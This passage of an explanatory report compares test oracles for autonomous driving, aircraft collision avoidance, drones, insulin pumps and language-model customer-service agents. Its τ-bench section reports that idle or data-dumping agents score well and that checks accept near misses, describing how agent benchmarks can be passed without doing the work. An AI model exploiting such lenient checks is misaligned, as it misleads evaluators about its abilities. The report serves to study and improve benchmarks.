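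Unusual but correct outputs cause false alarms. A car that passes behind a lorry disappears from view for a moment, and parked cars seen from the end of the row overlap in the picture. The flicker check also needs a high enough frame rate, and the team could not use it on the nuScenes data, which had only two frames per second.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

A reference driver model is a program that calculates when an attentive person would react to a danger and how they would brake or swerve. Xiao and colleagues used such models to decide which simulated collisions were the tested car's fault. Companies and regulators also use them to set a pass mark.

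*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's own benchmark, NIEON, which models a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Every real driver looks away sometimes, so nobody meets this standard all the time. Waymo also has the model try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, which is an advantage no person has. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, calls the model pioneering because it considers swerving as well as braking.

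In each test, another road user does something surprising, such as jumping from the back of a double-parked truck into the car's path. Waymo groups similar scenarios and requires its software to do about as well as the model, or better, in each group. It makes this comparison for both collisions and serious injuries. Before starting driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software met both requirements.

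The requirement applies to a group of similar scenarios, so the software can pass even if it hits a pedestrian whom the model would have avoided, as long as it does well enough in the others. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every variation is impractical, partly because the model gets three attempts.

The benchmark also covers only the scenarios Waymo thought to include. To check for gaps, the company reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. Its library had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%), so Waymo added more scenarios. In 46 of those cases, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library didn't cover. The tests also count only collisions and injuries, so a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone would not fail.

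Regulators have used driver models to decide which collisions a car should be able to prevent. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, UN Regulation 157 provides two such models. The regulation, adopted in 2021, covers automated driving on motorways.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near misses in which a slower car had cut in front of an American driver, who braked in time. It reconstructed how the cars moved and replaced the human driver with each model in turn.

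| Compared with the human driver | "Competent and careful" model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a collision | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

*Results from Olleja and colleagues.*

The "competent and careful" model starts to react when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Suppose the other car is 20 metres ahead when the reaction begins, and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. By the time the model brakes, the gap is 8.5 metres, but it needs about 9.5 metres to match the other car's speed, so it collides. A person who anticipated the lane change could have braked earlier.

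A regulator who used this model would excuse a car for three collisions that ordinary drivers avoided, because the model classes them as unpreventable. Olleja and colleagues consider the fuzzy model too careful, possibly because it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements. It could class a collision as preventable when few people would have avoided it, and a car that drove reasonably could then fail.

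The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the team included only drivers who avoided a collision. The team also excluded drivers who steered out of danger, since both models can only brake.

### Asking a model that looks at pictures

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. A tester can show it pictures of a drive and ask whether the driving was reasonable, without writing a formula for every rule. Human raters can answer the same question, but collecting their answers takes much longer.

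Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, had models choose the better of two planned paths. The team selected scenes where NAVSIM's rule score seemed likely to differ from human judgement, such as when a driver moved slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle. Sun and colleagues had models score the *DriveJudge* clips of human driving, which annotators had labelled as reasonable or not.

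| Judge | Task | Agreement with people | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without extra training | Choose between two paths | 55.2% | 78.2% (always choose the human driver's path) |
| DriveCritic, trained for the task | Choose between two paths | 76.0% | 78.2% (as above) |
| GPT-5.4, without extra training | Accept or reject a clip | 76.7% | 76.7% (accept every clip) |
| DriveJudge, trained for the task | Accept or reject a clip | 84.0% | 76.7% (as above) |

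*Based on results from Song and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. The figures for clips use each judge's best pass mark.*

Only DriveJudge did better than the simple alternative. DriveCritic did not know which path the human had driven, so even matching that alternative would have been an achievement. GPT-5.4's 76.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored a reasonable clip higher than a failure only about 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. DriveJudge did so 79% of the time.

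The main author of the DriveCritic paper alone labelled all 1,166 test pairs, and the team did not measure whether anyone else would agree with the labels. The trained model also changed its verdict in 18% of pairs when the team swapped only the order of the two paths.

Part of the problem may be unclear instructions. When Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 detailed instructions based on the annotator's own guidelines, it agreed with the annotator on 82% of the pairs that differed only in progress. But writing detailed guidelines takes some of the same work as writing rules. The best models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 and may do better.

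Another weakness is measuring distances from pictures. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a model that scored driving directly did not detect a car straying from its lane in a left turn. DriveJudge uses ordinary programs for such measurements. After training, a small version of DriveJudge ranked a reasonable clip above a failure 78% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained to score driving directly.

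*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on unusual scenes, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a fire hose lying across the road. The model watched part of a video, cut off 2.5 seconds before the end so that the outcome could not influence its prediction, and predicted whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The program then compared this prediction with what the car did.

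The method gave the right verdict for 83% of 235 computer-generated clips, compared with 74.5% when the model watched the whole video and judged it in one step. The method missed 25 of 110 clips of bad driving and wrongly flagged 15 of 125 clips of good driving. A verdict counted as right if it matched what the team had told the video generator to show. Human reviewers checked the clips, but these figures don't directly measure agreement with independent human judges.

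Most of the errors the method missed were the more dangerous kind. In a version where people chose when to end each video, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. A typical clip took 47 seconds to judge, which is acceptable for checking recorded tests but far too slow for use in a moving car.

Smaller models can run faster but may miss more hazards. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a model meant to produce an output once or twice a second. On video, it found about 77% of the hazards, but only 10.6% when the team compressed it heavily to save computing power. The uncompressed or lightly compressed versions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 50.8%. This implies that only about 38% of their alarms were correct.

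Testers can make a judge more cautious by adjusting its alarm threshold. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this for two models using labelled examples from a simulator. Before the adjustment, one model flagged under 5% of the unsafe cases and the other about 39%. Afterwards, both flagged nearly 90%. But the adjustment needs labels, and according to the paper, reliable ones are hard to get for failures such as not giving way or ignoring a traffic signal. Testers would most want a label-free judge for these failures.

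### How the oracles compare

| Oracle | What it needs | What it misses | What it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash oracle | A report that the software has crashed or hung | Wrong behaviour that leaves the software running | Intended error messages, or crashes of the simulator |
| Rule check | A formula, thresholds and measurements of the scene | Faults that no rule covers, or that faulty measurements hide | Justified exceptions, or driving that breaks a badly written formula |
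| Metamorphic relation | A change with a known effect on the right answer | Errors that satisfy the relation in both runs | Correct reactions to a change that mattered |
| Differential testing | Two or more systems that do the same job | Errors that the systems share | Different answers that are both acceptable |
| Model assertion | Related outputs and a rule about how they should fit together | Errors that stay the same from frame to frame | Unusual but real events, such as a car passing behind a lorry |
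| Reference driver model | A realistic driver model and a set of scenarios | Collisions that a lenient model also has, and violations without a collision | Collisions that only an overcautious model would avoid |
| Vision-language model | Pictures, instructions and human verdicts to check it against | Small errors in position and some unusual hazards | Sensible driving in scenes that it misinterprets |

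## Do domain-rule checks work outside driving?

Traffic law gives testers of driving software a ready-made list of rules, though often a vague one. Other automated systems have rules too. Engineers specify what an aircraft's avoidance system should advise, drone manuals state when a parachute may open, doctors set limits for blood glucose, and airlines tell staff which tickets they may change. Evidence from these four domains suggests that rule checks work best when there are few rules, the rules refer to measured quantities, and doing nothing also counts as a failure. But one aircraft system that met all three conditions still had dangerous faults that the rule checks did not detect.

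### Aircraft that turn to avoid each other

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the answers in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. This was a lot of memory for aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which took up less than 3 megabytes together. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The instructions are to carry on ("clear of conflict"), turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

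Testers therefore had something that driving lacks, a table of reference answers. But the table covers only separate points, while a network's inputs can take any value in between. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules that cover whole ranges of inputs. Rule 3 concerns two fast aircraft meeting head-on:

other aircraft straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching ⇒ the advice is not "clear of conflict".

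Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule. Each unit in these networks computes max(0, x), so it either passes its value on or outputs 0. Once the program fixes which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try. Reluplex therefore starts without fixing the units, and splits the problem into two cases only when it repeatedly fails to make a unit's input and output match max(0, x). If no input breaks the rule, the rule holds for the whole input range, apart from possible rounding errors, whereas a simulated drive tests only one run.

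Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of a rule and a network. The rule held in 130 and failed in 36, and the program ran out of time on the other five. One failure exposed an input where a network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network. The other 35 failures broke rule 2, under which "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team describes this behaviour as acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so by that judgement these 35 failures were false alarms.

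Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for networks this small. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove rule 1 for 41 networks. The best tool in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) settled all 186 cases in a slightly larger set, finding that the rule held in 139 and failed in 47.

The rules' main weakness is that each covers a single piece of advice, while avoiding a collision takes a series. Under rule 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so when they are 1,800 feet apart, they are less than a second from meeting. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, barely changes an aircraft's course in that time. Proving rule 3 therefore doesn't show that the network tells the aircraft to turn early enough.

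Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters between two aircraft. They started from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They then worked backwards second by second, looking for starting positions from which the networks' advice would lead to one. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed the advice instantly and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually found a dangerous encounter in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into that path.

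Random tests can easily miss such cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 near collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Comparing the networks with the original table might not have helped either, because a network that copied the table perfectly would also copy any flaw in it.

### Drones and their manuals

*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) tested three popular flight-control programs, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, against rules taken from manuals and programmers' comments. These are conventional programs, but testers still have no list of correct motor speeds for every gust of wind. Writing the 56 rules in metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic, took two of the researchers about 13 hours.

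One rule comes from ArduPilot's instructions for its parachute:

always (parachute opens ⇒ motors armed, no flip or acrobatic mode, not climbing, and above the minimum altitude).

The tool, PGFuzz, runs the software in a simulator and changes its settings, the pilot's commands and conditions such as wind. It favours changes that bring the drone closer to breaking a rule, using a number much like the robustness value. In the paper's worked example, the parachute opens at 106 metres, above the 100-metre minimum, but the drone has just climbed 2 metres, so the number is −0.02 and the tool reports a violation. When a pilot released the parachute by hand, ArduPilot checked only the altitude. When PGFuzz released it during a flip, the drone lost control and hit the ground.

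PGFuzz found 156 bugs in 48 hours. Ninety crashed the software and 66 (42%) did not. Of those 66, 20 made the drone hit the ground, 25 made it unstable, and 21 caused other unexpected behaviour, such as failing to enter a safe mode after losing the GPS signal. A crash oracle would have missed all 66, and one that also checked whether the drone hit the ground would still have missed 46.

All 90 software crashes violated the same rule, which requires the drone to send regular signals to the ground. That rule, one of 56, was in effect a crash oracle. The guided search was also important, since random inputs exposed at most 63 bugs, all of them software crashes. In the LawBreaker experiments, by contrast, random testing found most of the traffic violations that a guided search did.

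Developers were less likely to acknowledge bugs that left the software running. They acknowledged 74 of the 90 software crashes but only 32 of the other 66 bugs. Part of the difference comes from Paparazzi, whose developers acknowledged none of its 17 bugs. Its documentation was so thin that the team could derive only five rules, mostly from comments in the code. ArduPilot's developers declined to fix 71 of the software crashes, saying that users are responsible for choosing safe settings.

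The manuals also left out some numbers. ArduPilot's brake mode should stop the drone, but the rule had no time limit. PGFuzz measured the stopping time in 100 trials and used the longest, 12.7 seconds, as the limit. This avoids false alarms, but if the software always brakes too slowly, the rule will accept it. Kim and colleagues also had to exclude some violations that weren't the software's fault, such as those caused by a simulator setting that turned off the engine.

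### Insulin pumps

An automated insulin system, or artificial pancreas, measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Nobody can look up the ideal dose at a given moment, partly because it depends on what the person eats next. Doctors do have targets for the day as a whole, and *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) turns three of them into formulas. Over 24 hours, with glucose in milligrams per decilitre:

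- Glucose is below 70 for less than 4% of the time.
- Glucose is above 180 for less than 25% of the time.
- Glucose is between 70 and 180 for at least 70% of the time.

Under an ordinary "always" rule, one reading of 69 would make the whole day fail. The paper instead adds an operator that measures the total time a condition holds. A reading every five minutes gives 288 a day, so the first rule allows at most 11 low readings. The third rule never changes the verdict, because any day that satisfies the first two has more than 71% of its readings in the target range.

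These rules penalise inaction. A pump that never delivered insulin would not cause low glucose, but it would break the second rule because the person's glucose would rise.

The rules don't account for how low a reading is. Fifty-five minutes at 40, which is dangerously low, would pass, while an hour at 69 would fail. Some verdicts also come late. If there have been no low readings, a program can't confirm that the first rule holds until less than an hour of the day remains. It can report a violation at the twelfth low reading, but by then the person has had low glucose for about an hour.

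A faster check has to assess the dose itself. For example, a rule could forbid the pump from increasing insulin while glucose is low and falling. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes monitors meant to predict hazards from the situation in which the controller acts.

The evidence is thinner here than for aircraft or drones. The 2025 paper ran its formulas on 100 simulated glucose records with different meals and doses. This shows that a program can check the rules as readings arrive, but it doesn't measure how many faulty controllers the rules would catch.

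### Agents that follow a company policy

*τ-bench* (2024) tests language-model agents on customer-service work for an airline and a shop, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while another language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required information.

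This check doesn't need a formula for every clause of the policy. If the agent charges for the wrong number of bags, the final booking is wrong, whichever clause it misread. But when a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it benefits in the same way as a parked car judged only by prohibitions. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the shop tasks. A GPT-4o agent that could read the policy and use the tools passed 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which output all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

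*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. At least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%. GPT-5 may still have been more useful than an agent that did nothing, since the idle agent fails every task that requires a change to the database. The score combines acting correctly with leaving things alone, and an agent can get more than a third of the marks without being able to act correctly.

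A later version, τ²-bench, still had this problem in 2026. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested its checks on 146 airline and banking tasks, using attempts they knew to be right or wrong. They made "near misses" by removing a step from each task's reference solution or slightly changing a value. They also made harmless variations, such as looking up an extra record.

The checks gave the right verdict on every attempt for 89 tasks. For 23 others, all airline tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. For a further 33, the checks rejected the inactive agent but accepted at least one near miss, and on average they caught only 53% of the near misses. None of the checks rejected a harmless variation, so every error was a missed fault.

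One remedy is to require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal. The trace of its actions would show whether it had done so. But the check would need to accept different ways of finding the same information, or it would reject good agents.

### When the rule is clear but the check is wrong

Programmers make mistakes when turning company policies into checks, even though the policies often contain exact numbers, which should be easier to check than "a safe distance". *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine tests of whether AI systems can apply written rules. In one scheduling task, the instructions allowed at most one hour between requests, but the check allowed 24 hours. In another task, the agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. The check looked only for the cost, so an agent that gave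 the wrong answer about the budget still got full marks.

Other errors penalised correct answers. In a set of tax problems, the instructions required replacing a negative amount with zero at one step, but the program that calculated the reference answers omitted this step. In one case, the reference answer was a refund of $387, although the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting the error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. A separate tax test deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million.

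Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, estimated how often such checks reject good work. They re-examined 150 runs that five tests of web and desktop agents had marked as failures. Sixteen had succeeded, and in another seven the task itself was broken, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. They found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, which tests agents on office software. But the scheduling check that allowed 24 hours belongs to WorkArena++, a related test, and they looked only at failures, which cannot reveal that a check is too lenient.

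*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that reviewing the checks once before release may not be enough. Writing checks automatically also has problems. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model write checks for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, even the checks from their improved method accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The generated checks were mostly too strict, while the official ones they audited tended to be too lenient.

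### Which conditions matter most?

| Domain | Rules | What the check measures | Does doing nothing fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 10 | Positions, headings and speeds | Yes, when the other aircraft is close |
| Drones | 56 | The simulated drone's state and settings | Under some rules, such as entering a safe mode |
| Insulin pumps | 3 | Glucose readings | Yes, because glucose rises |
| τ-bench airline tasks | A written policy | The final database and some messages | Not when the right response is to refuse |

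Having few rules seems the least important condition, and precise documentation appears to matter more. The drone checks worked well with 56 rules, and Paparazzi, the program with the fewest, had no confirmed bugs. A short list is easier to check for mistakes but covers less behaviour.

Measured quantities matter more, because a program can apply a rule about altitude or glucose without interpreting a picture. But the measurements have to cover what the rule is about. τ-bench has an exact record of its database, but that record can't show whether an agent refused a request for the right reason. Even with exact measurements, a check can give wrong results if someone mistypes the limit in the rule.

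The evidence is clearest for penalising inaction, since an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of the τ²-bench tasks. But penalising inaction isn't sufficient either, because the 33 checks that accepted near misses all rejected an idle agent.

The four cases also suggest that the rules should cover both individual actions and their eventual result. The ACAS Xu rules checked each instruction separately and missed the collisions that a series of instructions could cause. τ-bench has the opposite weakness, as it checks the final database and can miss an agent that never read the customer's booking. The three insulin rules likewise check the day's glucose but not the doses. The drone rules covered both actions and results, from the conditions for opening a parachute to whether the drone held its altitude afterwards.
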